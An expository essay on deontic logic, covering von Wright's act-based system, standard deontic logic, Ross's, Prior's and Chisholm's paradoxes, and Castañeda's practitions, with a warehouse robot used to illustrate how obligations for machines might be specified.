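# Restricting Obligation Operators to Agents' Actions, and Specifying What AI Agents Must Do

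## What an obligation operator can apply to

Deontic logic studies what follows from statements about obligation, permission and prohibition. For example, if you must return a friend's car by noon, then keeping it past noon is forbidden. The subject took its modern form in 1951, when the philosopher G. H. von Wright published "Deontic Logic" in the journal *Mind*. He held that the things people call obligatory or forbidden are acts. Most logicians soon came to hold instead that any state of affairs can be obligatory, whether or not it involves anyone's action. *Deontic Action Logics* (Areces, Cassano and colleagues, 2025) places this split between prescriptions about actions and prescriptions about propositions at the very beginning of the field.

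The disagreement over what an obligation operator can apply to matters to anyone who has to specify what a machine must do, because the operator's grammar determines which duties can be written and what counts as meeting them.

### Names, predicates, sentences and operators

"The door is closed" is a sentence, and it is either true or false. "The robot" is a name, and so are "theft" and "closing the door", which name kinds of action. Names are neither true nor false. Removing a name from a sentence leaves a predicate, such as "… is closed" or "… is a crime", and filling the gap with a name makes a sentence again.

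A logical operator also forms sentences, but usually from other sentences. "It is not the case that" (written ¬) goes in front of a sentence, and "and" (&), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) join two. Since ¬p is itself a sentence, ¬ can go in front of it again, giving ¬¬p.

The deontic operators are O for obligatory, P for permitted and F for forbidden, and the expression an operator applies to is its complement. O can be modeled on either of two English constructions. In "It is obligatory that the door is closed", "it is obligatory that" works like negation and applies to a sentence. In "Closing the door is obligatory", "is obligatory" works like a predicate and applies to a name. Von Wright's 1951 system followed the second model, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* lists formulas that this choice rules out. If A names an act, OA is a sentence but A is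 not, so OOA is ungrammatical. So is A → OA, which would amount to "if to run, then it is obligatory to run". "OA, and not A", which would report a broken obligation, is ungrammatical too.

### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic (SDL) follows the first model. O can go before any sentence p, and Op means "it is obligatory that p" or "it ought to be that p". SDL defines permission, Pp, as ¬O¬p and prohibition, Fp, as O¬p. It adds two axioms and a rule to ordinary propositional logic.

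- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
- D: Op → ¬O¬p
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem, then Op is a theorem.

Suppose it ought to be that if the door is closed then the alarm is on, and it ought to be that the door is closed. By K, it ought to be that the alarm is on. D rules out contradictory obligations. Necessitation is the odd one of the three because it makes every logical truth obligatory, including "either the door is closed or it is not". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) treats the rule as a convenience that keeps SDL within a well-studied family of logics. It also records the objection that presumably nothing was obligatory before any rational agents existed, whereas SDL implies that something is obligatory at every time.

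The usual interpretation of SDL uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Relative to any given world, some worlds are ideal, meaning that everything obligatory in the given world holds in them. Op is true in a world when p is true in every world that is ideal relative to it. The only other condition is that there is always at least one ideal world. This condition makes D valid, because if Op and O¬p were both true, p would be both true and false in that ideal world.

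K and necessitation together yield a rule, often called inheritance, that anything that follows logically from an obligation is also obligatory. If q follows logically from p, then p → q is a theorem, so O(p → q) is a theorem by necessitation, and by K we get Op → Oq. Much of the criticism of SDL is directed at this rule.

### The door and the robot

Compare two sentences about a warehouse at night:

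(1) The door ought to be closed.

(2) The robot ought to close the door.

Philosophers call the first an ought-to-be and the second an ought-to-do, and sometimes use the German terms *Seinsollen* and *Tunsollen*. In SDL, (1) is Oc and (2) is Or, where c stands for "the door is closed" and r for "the robot closes the door".

The two formulas can differ in truth value. Suppose there are three ideal worlds. The robot closes the door in one, a guard closes it in another, and a gust of wind closes it in the third. Oc is true because the door is closed in all three, but Or is false because the robot closes it in only one. If the robot's world were the only ideal one, both formulas would be true. By inheritance, Or implies Oc, since the robot cannot close the door without the door's being closed, but Oc does not imply Or.

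Suppose the door stays open all night. This violates what (1) requires, but (1) doesn't specify whether the robot, the guard, or nobody is at fault. If (2) is violated, the robot is at fault. SDL can't identify the robot, however, because r is a single letter without parts, and only a human reader knows that it concerns a robot.

The case is harder if a gust shuts the door while the robot stands idle. Sentence (1) is satisfied, since it requires only that the door be closed. On the SDL reading of (2), the robot has broken its obligation, because Or is true and r is false. Von Wright's later work suggests a third verdict, that the robot has neither obeyed nor disobeyed. In *Act and Ability*, a chapter of *Norm and Action* (1963), he argues that an agent can close a door only if the door is open and does not close "of itself", through some natural cause. His example is a spring, but wind also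 fits the description. In a later chapter, *The Analysis of Norms*, he uses the same condition to determine when a command applies. An order to close the door does not apply if the door is about to shut anyway. An engineer has to choose among these verdicts, because the English sentence is compatible with all three.

The last difference is that (2) contains a verb of action, while (1) describes only a condition of the door. One effect is that (1) is vague about time. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the formal analysis of institutions, distinguishes achievement obligations, which require a state to come about before a deadline, from maintenance obligations, which require it to last until the deadline. "The door ought to be closed" could be either. "Close the door" is less ambiguous because closing is a change from open to closed. Von Wright counts keeping a door closed as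 a different act with the same end state.

The restriction is the thesis that the complement of a deontic operator must express an agent's action. Under it, some version of (2) is well formed, but (1) is not. Part of its appeal is that it rules out strange obligations that SDL accepts, such as "It is obligatory that the moon is eclipsed tonight." *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) gives the same example, noting that an eclipse is possible but is not something an agent ought to bring about. However, the restriction still allows "The robot ought to see to it that the moon is eclipsed", which has an agent and an action. Excluding that sentence requires a separate principle, which the same paper formulates as "ought implies ability": if an agent ought to bring something about, then it is possible that the agent sees to it.

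### Four forms of the restriction

Logicians and AI researchers have built the restriction into their notation in different ways. Here is the robot's duty in four of them.

| Complement | The robot's duty | Is the complement true or false? | Is the robot in the complement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of an act | O(closing the door) | Neither | No |
| Practition | O(the robot, to close the door) | Neither | Yes |
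| Agentive sentence | O(the robot sees to it that the door is closed) | One or the other | Yes |
| Typed event | O(the robot performs the action *close*) | One or the other | Yes |

In logics that restrict the obligation operator O to agents' actions, "the door is closed" cannot stand alone after O, so a gust of wind that shuts the door never counts as doing what the formula requires.

In the act-name form, which von Wright used in 1951, O applies to a kind of action with no agent, so the context has to supply the robot. The practition form comes from the philosopher Héctor-Neri Castañeda, whose practitions are actions considered as things to be done. *Models of the Chisholm set* (2016) illustrates it with a man who ought to help a neighbor. The operator there takes two inputs, the man and the infinitive "to go help the neighbor", instead of one sentence reporting that he goes. In the agentive-sentence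 form, O applies to a sentence that must begin with an agent and "sees to it that", or "stit", and does not specify how the agent does so. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses a formula of this type for the obligations of a software agent that learns from rewards. In the typed-event form, O also applies to a sentence, but one that reports an event of a labelled type, such as *close*, performed by the robot.

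The typed-event form is more common in computing than in philosophy. The logician Goranko uses a closely related form in *How deontic logic ought to be*, where Perform_a(α) is the proposition that agent a performs action α. But Goranko applies the obligation operator directly to α rather than to that proposition, and writes the agent as a subscript on the operator. Propositions, actions and norms remain separate categories of expression.

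A robot can satisfy one of the last two forms without satisfying the other. If it kicks away a doorstop and lets a spring pull the door shut, it has seen to it that the door is closed, but it has performed no event of type *close* unless the programmer has counted kicking doorstops under that type. If the robot instead runs its *close* routine and the latch fails to catch, the door is open. The robot has still complied if *close* labels the routine, because the label doesn't guarantee the result. Von Wright would not call this closing the door, since on the account in *Act and Ability* an act has to end in its result.

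### Five questions to put to each system

The systems and applications in the following sections differ in aim and notation, but asking the same questions about each makes it possible to compare them.

1. What can be written? The 1951 system has no formula for a broken obligation, which would be a serious gap in software meant to detect violations. Nested obligations are another test. A safety officer may have a duty to impose a duty on the robot, and this seems to call for one O inside another. The restriction need not forbid that, because issuing an order is itself an act. *Governing Governance* takes a mixed line, with ought-to-do for norms that govern agents' actions and ought-to-be for norms that govern other norms.

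2. Which unwanted inferences does the system block? Suppose a storm has blown the door open, and it ought to be that the storm blew it open and the robot closes it. By inheritance, SDL yields the conclusion that the storm ought to have blown it open. Under the restriction nobody can write that conclusion, since storms are not agents. But SDL also takes us from "the robot ought to close the door" to "it ought to be that the robot closes the door or burns it down". Both halves describe actions of the robot, so a rule about complements does not obviously help; something has to change in the rules of inference. (These are warehouse versions of two standard puzzles, the Good Samaritan and Ross's paradox.)

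3. Is the agent named, and where? The name can sit in the complement, as a subscript on the operator, or nowhere. The position matters because the one who bears a duty may differ from the one who acts. In *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* the operator means "it ought to be the case for agent i that", and with such an operator one could write that it ought to be the case for the guard that the robot closes the door.

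4. How does the system express omissions? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through an example with a candle that carries over to doors. "The robot ought not to see to it that the door is closed" leaves the guard free to close it. "The robot ought to see to it that the door is not closed" is stronger on most accounts, and may require the robot to stop the guard. Both differ from "it is not the case that the robot ought to see to it that the door is closed", which merely lets the robot off. A system with act names has more trouble here. In the *Preface* to *Norm and Action*, von Wright looks back at the 1951 notation and asks whether "not-A" means leaving the act undone or undoing it, a doubt that helped to destroy the original system.

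5. How does the system express duties about outcomes? Often the designer does not care about the door and wants the room to stay warm. In SDL that is simply O(the room is warm), with nobody responsible. In the stit form the robot ought to see to it that the room is warm, which raises the question of what happens when no available action guarantees it. With named actions the designer has to work out which of them produce warmth and command those. Von Wright's distinction between the result of an act and its consequences explains why this is risky. That the door ends up closed belongs to the very idea of closing it, but what happens to the temperature depends on the weather, and on an evening when the air outside is warmer than the air inside, a robot that obeys O(closing the door) keeps the room cold.

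## Von Wright's 1951 system: obligations on acts

Von Wright opens the 1951 paper by asking what sort of thing people call obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and answers that these things are acts. A word like "theft" can mean a kind of conduct or one particular theft. He uses "act" for the kind and "act-individual" for the particular case. In his system, only acts in this sense are obligatory, permitted or forbidden.

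An agent either performs an act or does not, and von Wright calls these two possibilities the act's performance-values for that agent. They work like truth and falsity in propositional logic, and he uses them to define compound acts. An agent performs the negation of repaying a loan if and only if he does not repay it. He performs A & B by performing both acts, A ∨ B by performing at least one, and A → B by doing anything except A without B. Some of these compounds are odd. A person who has never promised anything performs "if promising, then keeping the promise", and a robot that stands idle beside an open door performs "not closing the door".

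Von Wright uses the same signs to join act names and to join sentences. In O(A & B), the sign & joins two act names, and in OA & OB it joins two sentences.

### Are acts predicates of agents?

So far, "repaying the loan" behaves like the predicate "… repays the loan". The predicate is true of exactly those agents who perform the act, and compound acts correspond to compound predicates in the same way. One could therefore read von Wright's operators as applying to predicates of agents.

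But he defines an act as a property of deeds, so theft is a property of individual thefts, not of thieves. Hilpinen and McNamara (2012), in *Deontic Logic: A Historical Survey and Introduction*, accordingly read his act names as general terms for individual acts. Treating acts as properties of deeds gives different results for compound acts than treating them as properties of agents. Suppose a robot closes the door and a minute later switches on the alarm. The robot has performed both acts, so it has performed their conjunction, yet no single deed was both a door-closing and an alarm-switching. Negation raises the same problem. Switching on the alarm is a deed that is not a door-closing, but the robot has not performed "not closing the door", because it closed the door. In 1951 von Wright explains acts through deeds and compound acts through agents, and he does not notice that the two explanations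 can conflict.

A also lacks the place for an agent's name that a predicate of agents has, so no formula of the system can state that the robot closed the door, or that the duty to close it is the robot's and not the guard's. The system therefore suits rules addressed to whoever reads them better than duties assigned to particular agents. Agents appear only in the closing remarks, where von Wright observes that deontic propositions could be relative to a moral code, or to persons, as in "x is permitted to do A" and "x permits y to do A". With quantifiers one could then write "somebody permits everybody to do A". He warns that such systems are complicated and that a decision method exists for many interesting cases but not for all.

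### Permission comes first

The only undefined deontic notion is permission. Von Wright defines the others from it.

| Notion | Definition | His example |
|---|---|---|
| A is forbidden | ¬PA | Theft |
| A is obligatory (OA) | ¬P¬A | Obeying the law, since disobeying it is forbidden |
| A is indifferent | PA & P¬A | Smoking in a smoking compartment |
| A and B are incompatible | ¬P(A & B) | Giving a promise and not keeping it |
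| Doing A commits one to doing B | O(A → B), which amounts to ¬P(A & ¬B) | Giving a promise commits one to keeping it |

The pattern comes from modal logic, where "necessary" means "not possibly not". In *Valor, norma y acción en mis escritos filosóficos*, an autobiographical essay, von Wright (1999) recalls that he had been working on the parallel between "possible", "impossible" and "necessary" and the quantifiers "some", "no" and "all". While talking with friends about ethics, he saw that "permitted", "forbidden" and "obligatory" seemed to fit the same scheme, and he quickly wrote the paper and sent it to *Mind*. By 1999 he had long since rejected the equation of "forbidden" with "not permitted", and he thought it ironic that deontic logic had grown out of a mistake. He objected that the equation confuses norms with statements about which norms exist. If a warehouse robot's manual does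 not mention the fire doors, it contains no rule against opening them, but nobody has given the robot permission to open them either.

### The three principles

The Principle of Deontic Distribution is P(A ∨ B) ↔ PA ∨ PB, where ↔ means "if and only if". For example, talking loudly or smoking is permitted in the reading room if and only if at least one of the two is permitted. No similar principle holds for negation or conjunction. Knowing that not smoking is permitted doesn't tell us whether smoking is, since one railway compartment may allow it and the next may ban it. And you may be permitted to promise someone a book, and permitted not to give them the book, without being permitted to promise it and then not give it.

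The Principle of Permission is PA ∨ P¬A. If it failed for some act, both the act and its negation would be forbidden, and an agent would do wrong whatever it did. Von Wright is unsure at first whether this is illogical. He then accepts the principle because the act would otherwise be both obligatory and forbidden, a combination we reject in ordinary speech. The argument is weak, and he later withdrew it. In "On the Logic of Norms and Actions" (in Hilpinen's 1981 collection *New Studies in Deontic Logic*), he holds that a lawgiver who forbids both A and ¬A is irrational, but he hesitates to call the situation logically impossible.

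The Principle of Deontic Contingency leaves open whether a tautologous act is obligatory and whether a contradictory one is forbidden. "Closing the door or not closing it" names a tautologous act, which every agent performs whatever it does. SDL differs here because its rule of necessitation makes tautologies obligatory. In 1951 von Wright admits that he has no decisive argument for his principle. He reasons that people do not automatically know tautologies, even though tautologies are necessary, and decides that obligation resembles knowledge in this respect. In the 1981 essay he calls the necessitation rule "sheer nonsense" and supposes that other logicians tolerate it for the sake of formal elegance.

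Hilpinen and McNamara point out, however, that nothing can be obligatory in the 1951 system unless the tautologous act is obligatory too, so von Wright's refusal makes a difference only where there are no obligations at all. This answers the objection about the time before there were rational agents, since his logic allows a time without obligations and SDL does not. But as soon as the robot has one genuine duty, it also has the empty duty to close the door or not close it.

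### Deciding by truth-table

Von Wright wanted a mechanical test for whether a formula is a truth of deontic logic. Let A be closing the door and B switching on the alarm. An agent can then behave in four ways: A & B, A & ¬B, ¬A & B, and ¬A & ¬B. Every compound of A and B is equivalent to a disjunction of the ways it covers, except that a contradictory compound covers none. By the distribution principle, a compound is permitted if and only if at least one of the ways it covers is permitted. Whether an act is obligatory therefore depends only on which of the four ways are permitted.

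He works through the claim that OA and O(A → B) together entail OB. If closing the door is obligatory, and closing it commits one to switching on the alarm, then switching on the alarm should be obligatory. The three formulas can be expanded as follows.

- OA: neither ¬A & B nor ¬A & ¬B is permitted.
- O(A → B): A & ¬B is not permitted.
- OB: neither A & ¬B nor ¬A & ¬B is permitted.

Three of the four ways of behaving occur here, which gives eight rows.

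| P(A & ¬B) | P(¬A & B) | P(¬A & ¬B) | OA | O(A → B) | OB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | F | F | F |
| T | T | F | F | F | F |
| T | F | T | F | F | F |
| T | F | F | T | F | F |
| F | T | T | F | T | F |
| F | T | F | F | T | T |
| F | F | T | F | T | F |
| F | F | F | T | T | T |

Both premises are true only in the last row, and OB is true there too, so the entailment holds. The Principle of Permission did not affect this table. It matters when all four ways of behaving occur in a formula, because it removes the row in which all four are forbidden. A full table for two acts therefore has 15 rows. A table for three acts has 255 rows, and one for five acts has more than four billion, but the table is always finite.

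The method shows what follows from a given distribution of permissions but does not explain what makes a way of behaving permitted. Hilpinen and McNamara describe this as a gap that possible-worlds semantics later filled. The permitted ways of behaving play roughly the same role as SDL's ideal worlds, except that they describe only what an agent does.

Von Wright lists other laws that pass the test. Doing something permitted never commits one to doing something forbidden. Nobody can be unconditionally obliged to choose between forbidden alternatives, but an act that commits one to such a choice is itself forbidden. The philosopher Peter Geach had told him that Thomas Aquinas made the same distinction, holding that a person can be trapped in this way only because of an earlier wrong.

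### What the grammar keeps out

Since O applies only to names of acts, the grammar rules out both OOA and any complement that contains a fact. For example, in the instruction "If the door is open, close it", let p stand for "the door is open" and A for closing the door. O(p → A) is ill-formed because the arrow would have to join a sentence to an act name, but it operates on performance-values and p has none. The system allows O(opening the door → closing the door), which expresses a duty to close doors one has opened oneself, but it cannot express a duty to close doors that a guard or a storm has opened.

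The formula p → OA, with the fact outside the operator, is also unavailable, but for a different reason. The 1951 vocabulary has no letters for factual sentences. If it had them, the arrow could join p and OA, since both are sentences. The system cannot report a broken obligation for the same reason. Such a report needs a sentence like "the robot did not perform A" next to OA, outside the operator. These omissions, which are the serious ones for anyone writing rules for machines, therefore come from the limited vocabulary. Adding the missing sentences, as Goranko's framework does, would leave the restriction on O intact.

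Von Wright keeps acts and facts apart on the grounds that whether anyone performs an act implies nothing about whether it is obligatory. This is correct, but it also holds in SDL, where one can still write "Op and not p".

The grammar excludes natural events less strictly than it seems to. A storm blowing the door open is not an act, so its name should not replace A, but nothing in the notation marks A as the name of an act. In *Deontic Logics*, von Wright (1967) restated the system with variables for "proposition-like" entities and called it formally much the same as before. He offered two readings of the operator, "it is obligatory that" and "it is obligatory to see to it that", and the axioms are the same on both. So whatever one can prove about obligatory acts in this system, including the unwelcome results, one can also prove about obligatory states of affairs.

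### Ross's paradox

The Danish jurist and philosopher Alf Ross published his puzzle in 1941, ten years before von Wright's system. Hansen, in *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic*, explains that Ross was attacking a method for inferring one command from another. The method was to describe the situation in which someone has carried out the command, derive a consequence of that description in the usual way, and turn the consequence back into a command. By this method, "Post the letter!" yields "Post the letter or burn it!"

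The 1951 system reaches the same result. Let A be posting the letter and B burning it.

1. Suppose OA. By definition, ¬A is not permitted.
2. ¬A is the disjunction of ¬A & B and ¬A & ¬B, so by distribution neither of these is permitted.
3. In particular, ¬A & ¬B is not permitted.
4. But ¬A & ¬B is the negation of A ∨ B, so O(A ∨ B).

Posting and burning are both acts, and the same agent would perform them. The restriction has nothing to object to.

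The usual defence is that the conclusion is weak but harmless. Posting the letter satisfies the obligation to post or burn it, and O(A ∨ B) does not imply that burning is permitted. This is correct within the system, since step 2 already forbids burning the letter without posting it. Von Wright reports that he tried to accept this defence but was never quite satisfied with it.

The discomfort comes partly from how people understand "or". Someone who hears "you may work or relax" normally takes both to be allowed. If we added that principle to the system, so that P(A ∨ B) implied PA & PB, a single obligation would make every act permitted. OA gives O(A ∨ B) for any act B, which gives P(A ∨ B), which would then give PB.

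Hansen raises a different worry that does not depend on permission. If the derived command is a real command, then someone who burns the letter has obeyed it. Even the worst behavior satisfies infinitely many commands of this kind, so it is hard to see how they could guide anyone. A program that stored derived obligations alongside the original ones would record burning the letter as violating one obligation and fulfilling another.

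### Prior's paradox

In 1954, the logician Arthur Prior published his objection to von Wright's definition of commitment as O(A → B). Let A be stealing and B committing adultery. If stealing is forbidden, then stealing without committing adultery is also forbidden. By definition, this is equivalent to O(A → B), so stealing commits one to adultery.

The argument works for any B, so the thief is also committed to remaining faithful. Prior thought the result suggested the morality of someone who might as well be hanged for a sheep as for a lamb. The formula also misrepresents what people mean when they say that a wrong act commits one to something. A person who damages a neighbor's fence ought to repair it, and failing to repair it is usually a second wrong. In the 1951 system, O(damaging → repairing) holds simply because damaging is forbidden, and so does O(damaging → concealing the damage).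 A designer cannot use this formula to require a robot to report its own accidents, because it would be true whatever the robot was supposed to do afterwards.

Prior's paradox is Ross's with a negation added. Replacing A with ¬A in OA → O(A ∨ B) gives O¬A → O(¬A ∨ B), and ¬A ∨ B is the same act as A → B. But von Wright reacted to the two differently. According to Hansen, he regarded Prior's as a real difficulty, gave up O(A → B) as a definition of commitment, and in 1956 introduced the first dyadic deontic logic. A dyadic operator takes two inputs, so that O(B/A) means that B is obligatory given A, and the condition is no longer part of an ordinary "if … then". Roderick Chisholm's 1963 puzzle about what one ought to do after failing in a duty then raised further problems for conditional obligation. In 1967, von Wright found that the paradoxes return in his dyadic system with minor changes.

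### The inference behind both paradoxes

Since the restriction does not help, the fault (if there is one) must lie in the rules of inference. The most likely source is the step from O(A & B) to OA. Posting the letter is logically equivalent to posting it and either posting or burning it. So if posting it is obligatory and O distributes over "and", posting or burning it is obligatory too.

In the 1981 essay in Hilpinen's volume, von Wright rejects the step on other grounds. Someone has orders to enter a garden through a certain gate and finds the gate locked. If the order implied a separate duty to enter the garden, he would now have to jump the fence, but von Wright thinks no such duty follows. Hansen cites a similar case from the legal theorist Ota Weinberger, in which someone ought to keep the window closed and play the piano. It doesn't follow that he ought to play the piano, because playing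 with the window open might be forbidden.

Dropping the step altogether would also rule out many harmless inferences. Sven Danielsson proposed in 2005 to keep it only where the two parts are suitably independent. This blocks the derivation just given, because one cannot post the letter without posting-or-burning it. Hansen shows that the paradox returns as soon as there is a second duty, such as writing the letter (C). The agent then ought to do A & C, which is equivalent to the conjunction of A ∨ B with (A ∨ ¬B) & C. These two parts pass Danielsson's test, because an agent who neither posts nor burns the letter can still either write it or not. So O(A ∨ B) follows again.

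Hansen suggests being clearer about what O means. If OA means that A is necessary for satisfying all of an authority's demands, Ross's inference is unobjectionable, since nobody can post the letter without posting or burning it. I find no similar defense of the inference for someone who wants O(A ∨ B) to be an order.

On Hansen's reading, the formula is a test that every fully compliant plan passes, but a robot given it as its only instruction could burn the letter.

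### From act names to sentences

Other logicians soon abandoned act names and applied the operators to sentences instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *von Wright's 1951 System and SDL* lists Prior, Alan Ross Anderson, Stig Kanger and Jaakko Hintikka as doing so in work from 1955 to 1957. Von Wright did the same in revisions published in 1964 and 1965. Convenience was a large part of the attraction. Adding an operator to ordinary propositional logic is then enough to make conditional norms and nested obligations grammatical.

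There was also an argument for Hintikka's version, which Hilpinen and McNamara develop with the example of Bertie, who ought to pinch a cow-creamer. If "pinching the cow-creamer" is a general term for deeds, it has a gap for a particular deed, and we must fill or bind that gap to get a complete statement. The natural way to do so is with a quantifier, which gives "it ought to be that some deed is a pinching of the cow-creamer by Bertie". "Ought" now applies to a sentence. A prohibition becomes "it ought to be that no deed of Bertie's is a pinching of the cow-creamer", which removes the puzzle about what a negated act is. Hilpinen and McNamara add that such a logic can still be about what agents ought to do, provided its sentences report actions.

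Von Wright came to doubt that the translation always works. In the 1981 essay he compares "it is permitted to smoke" with "it is permitted that everyone smokes". The second allows a state of affairs in which everyone smokes, perhaps all at once, but the first need not. Similarly, each of forty robots could be permitted to use the charging bay even though it is not permitted that all forty use it.

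### Von Wright's later views

Von Wright was next concerned that neither act names nor plain sentences describe action fully enough. In his example, a window may be open because someone opened it or because someone stopped it from closing, and the first act may be obligatory while the second is strictly forbidden. In *Norm and Action* (1963) he therefore set out to base the logic of norms on a logic of action, and the logic of action on a logic of change.

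*Von Wright's Action Revisited* (Lucas 2006) reconstructs the later versions of this project. Classifying what an agent does requires knowing how things stand now, how they stand after the agent intervenes or does nothing, and how they would have stood without the agent. For the state "the door is closed", this gives eight cases.

| Now | With the agent | Without the agent | What the agent does |
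|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Closed | Open | Closes the door |
| Open | Open | Open | Leaves it open |
| Closed | Closed | Open | Keeps it closed |
| Closed | Open | Open | Lets it open |
| Closed | Open | Closed | Opens it |
| Closed | Closed | Closed | Leaves it closed |
| Open | Open | Closed | Keeps it from closing |
| Open | Closed | Closed | Lets it close |

The robot that stands idle while a gust shuts the door belongs in the last row. In the 1951 system, one can only ask whether the robot performed A, and the answer depends on what the system's user decides to count as closing the door.

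By 1981 von Wright had returned to operators on kinds of action, this time connecting them with individual deeds. A deed is forbidden if it falls under at least one forbidden kind. Since a single deed usually falls under several kinds, it can be obligatory and forbidden at once. In his example, the biblical Jephthah's killing of his daughter would have been obligatory because it kept a promise to God and forbidden because it was homicide. Similarly, a robot that closes a door may also be locking someone in, so a list of obligatory and forbidden kinds is of little use without a way to tell which kinds a given deed belongs to.

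Because of this change, von Wright had to give up another of the 1951 laws, the equivalence of O(A & B) with OA & OB. The garden gate example counts against one direction of the equivalence. He argues against the other by imagining someone ordered to shut the window and to shut the door. A button would shut both, but if that person can shut them one at a time, they have no duty to perform the single act that shuts both. Von Wright also allowed obligations on sentences, but he interpreted them as statements of what is necessary for some end and denied that a logic of such statements is a genuine logic of norms.

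That left the question of whether norms can have a logic at all. "You may not park here" can forbid parking or inform someone of the rules, and it is true or false only in the second use. In the 1980s von Wright came to think that there are no logical relations in the traditional sense between norms. In the 1999 essay, which gives his final answer, he defines substitutes for these relations. A set of norms is consistent if human action could bring about everything the set makes obligatory together with any one thing it permits. The set entails a further norm if adding the negation of that norm would make it inconsistent, where the negation of an obligation is a permission to the contrary. Goranko quotes a late remark in which von Wright says he has come full circle on whether logic reaches beyond truth and falsity. The remark does not concern whether obligations apply to acts.

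Ross's inference is valid under these definitions. The negation of "post the letter or burn it" is permission to do neither, and nobody can post the letter while doing neither. Von Wright had accepted the inference by 1983, when, as Hansen notes, he called the paradox "not in the least paradoxical". By then he also took the contents of norms to be states of affairs that human action can bring about. A closed door is such a state, unlike an eclipse of the moon, so "the door ought to be closed" can again be a norm.

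## Castañeda's practitions and the paradoxes of obligation

Von Wright's 1951 notation left no room for facts inside an obligation, so it could not express "if the door is open, close it". Héctor-Neri Castañeda, a philosopher at Indiana University, also wanted obligations to apply to actions, but he let facts stand beside the actions. Castañeda (1981) set out the idea in *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic*, a chapter that offers one solution for the whole family of puzzles. On this view, most of the paradoxes come from a single mistake. An obligation can mention an action without prescribing it, and logicians who put only sentences after O cannot mark the difference. (Castañeda dismisses Ross's paradox separately, as a confusion.)

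### Actions as circumstances and actions as things to do

In one of Castañeda's examples, an author must rewrite his footnotes if and only if he mislays them, and must send them to a colleague only if he rewrites them. Mislaying the footnotes is an action, but nobody requires it of him. Rewriting them is prescribed in the first clause and is a condition on sending them in the second.

A practition is an action considered as something for an agent to do. *Castañeda's Dystopia* (Kapitan 1984) contrasts the form "X does A", which expresses a proposition, with "X to do A", which expresses a practition. Commands and intentions have practitions as their contents. Castañeda gives practitions the values legitimate and non-legitimate instead of true and false, and he holds that practitions obey the same logic as propositions.

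Castañeda writes propositions with round brackets and practitions with square brackets. H(s, j) means "Smith helps Jones", and H[s, j] means "Smith to help Jones". The cases below don't need the full notation. A small letter such as h can stand for the proposition that someone does an action, and the matching capital H for the practition that prescribes it.

Any compound with at least one practition in it is itself a practition, so p & A and p → A both qualify. O applies only to practitions, and the result is a proposition. This makes Oh and OOH ungrammatical. Each O also carries a subscript for the source of the obligation, such as a contract or a moral code, which the formulas here omit. The main laws are:

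- O(p & A) ↔ (p & OA)
- O(p → A) ↔ (p → OA)
- O(A & B) ↔ (OA & OB)
- If A → B is a theorem, then OA → OB is a theorem.

The first two let a circumstance move into or out of the scope of the obligation operator. The last is SDL's inheritance rule, limited to practitions. The system can express two things that von Wright's original vocabulary could not: a duty to close a door that somebody else opened, as O(p → A), and the violation of an obligation, as OA & ¬a.

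### The Good Samaritan

Arthur Prior raised this puzzle in 1958. Smith ought to help Jones, whom thieves have robbed. But Smith cannot help Jones, whom thieves have robbed, unless thieves have robbed Jones. It seems to follow that thieves ought to have robbed Jones.

In SDL, let h be "Smith helps Jones" and r "thieves have robbed Jones".

1. O(h & r)
2. (h & r) → r, which is a theorem
3. Or, from 1 and 2 by inheritance

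The restriction to agents' actions makes the conclusion ungrammatical when a storm does the damage, but not in the robbery case, because thieves are agents and robbery is an action.

Castañeda writes the premise as O(H & r). By the first law, this is equivalent to r & OH, so it follows as a fact that thieves have robbed Jones. It does not follow that they ought to have robbed him, because that conclusion requires the practition R, "thieves to rob Jones", which H & r does not imply.

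Some logicians had tried to block the puzzle by limiting inheritance to the actions of one agent, or to future actions. Castañeda's counterexample is Arthur, who has a duty today to bandage his employer and will murder him a week from now. Both actions are Arthur's and both may lie in the future, so neither limit blocks the puzzle. Distinguishing the prescribed action (the bandaging) from the circumstance (the murder) still does.

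A simpler remedy is to keep SDL and write the premise as r & Oh, with the robbery outside the operator. Tomberlin and McGuinness, in *"Because" and Good Samaritans*, defend this approach and call Castañeda's distinction an unnecessary complication. They test it on a harder sentence: it ought to be that Mary helps Sue because Sue has been stabbed and only Mary is available. They conjecture that a "because" statement is a conjunction of the reason, the action and a link between them, which would allow the stabbing to be moved outside the obligation. They acknowledge that Castañeda's was the only existing system they knew of that could handle the case.

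Castañeda's best examples against the simpler remedy are those in which the circumstance can't be cleanly separated from what the agent must do. Suppose Jones's job is to know about wrongdoing in the office, and Smith has done something wrong. Jones ought to know that Smith did it. Knowing implies that Smith did it, but there is no agreed way to split knowledge into that fact and a purely mental part for Jones to bring about. The philosopher Lennart Åqvist had used this case against SDL. In Castañeda's system, "Jones to know that Smith did it" does not imply "Smith to do it", so there is no need to split knowledge in this way.

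Quantifiers cause similar trouble. "Someone who chaired a meeting last year must preside this year" becomes O∃x(C(x) & R[x]), where ∃x means "for some x". Moving C(x) outside O would lose the connection between the past chair and the future one. Leaving it inside implies, in SDL, that someone ought to have chaired a meeting last year, but in Castañeda's system it implies only that someone did. His theorem shows, however, that every formula without quantifiers is equivalent to one with no circumstance inside O. For rules as simple as the Samaritan's, then, placing O carefully achieves the same result as adding a second category of expression.

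### Chisholm's four sentences

A contrary-to-duty obligation applies once someone has broken another obligation. Roderick Chisholm's 1963 example has four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go to help his neighbors.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

All four could be true together, and none seems to follow from the others. The two formalizations below use g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them".

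| Sentence | SDL | Castañeda |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Og | OG |
| 2 | O(g → t) | O(g → T) |
| 3 | ¬g → O¬t | ¬g → O¬T |
| 4 | ¬g | ¬g |

In SDL, sentences 1 and 2 yield Ot by axiom K, while 3 and 4 yield O¬t. Axiom D rules out having both. Moving the operators does not help much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* shows with a parallel case that 2 follows from 4 if it is rewritten as g → Ot, and 3 follows from 1 if it is rewritten as O(¬g → ¬t).

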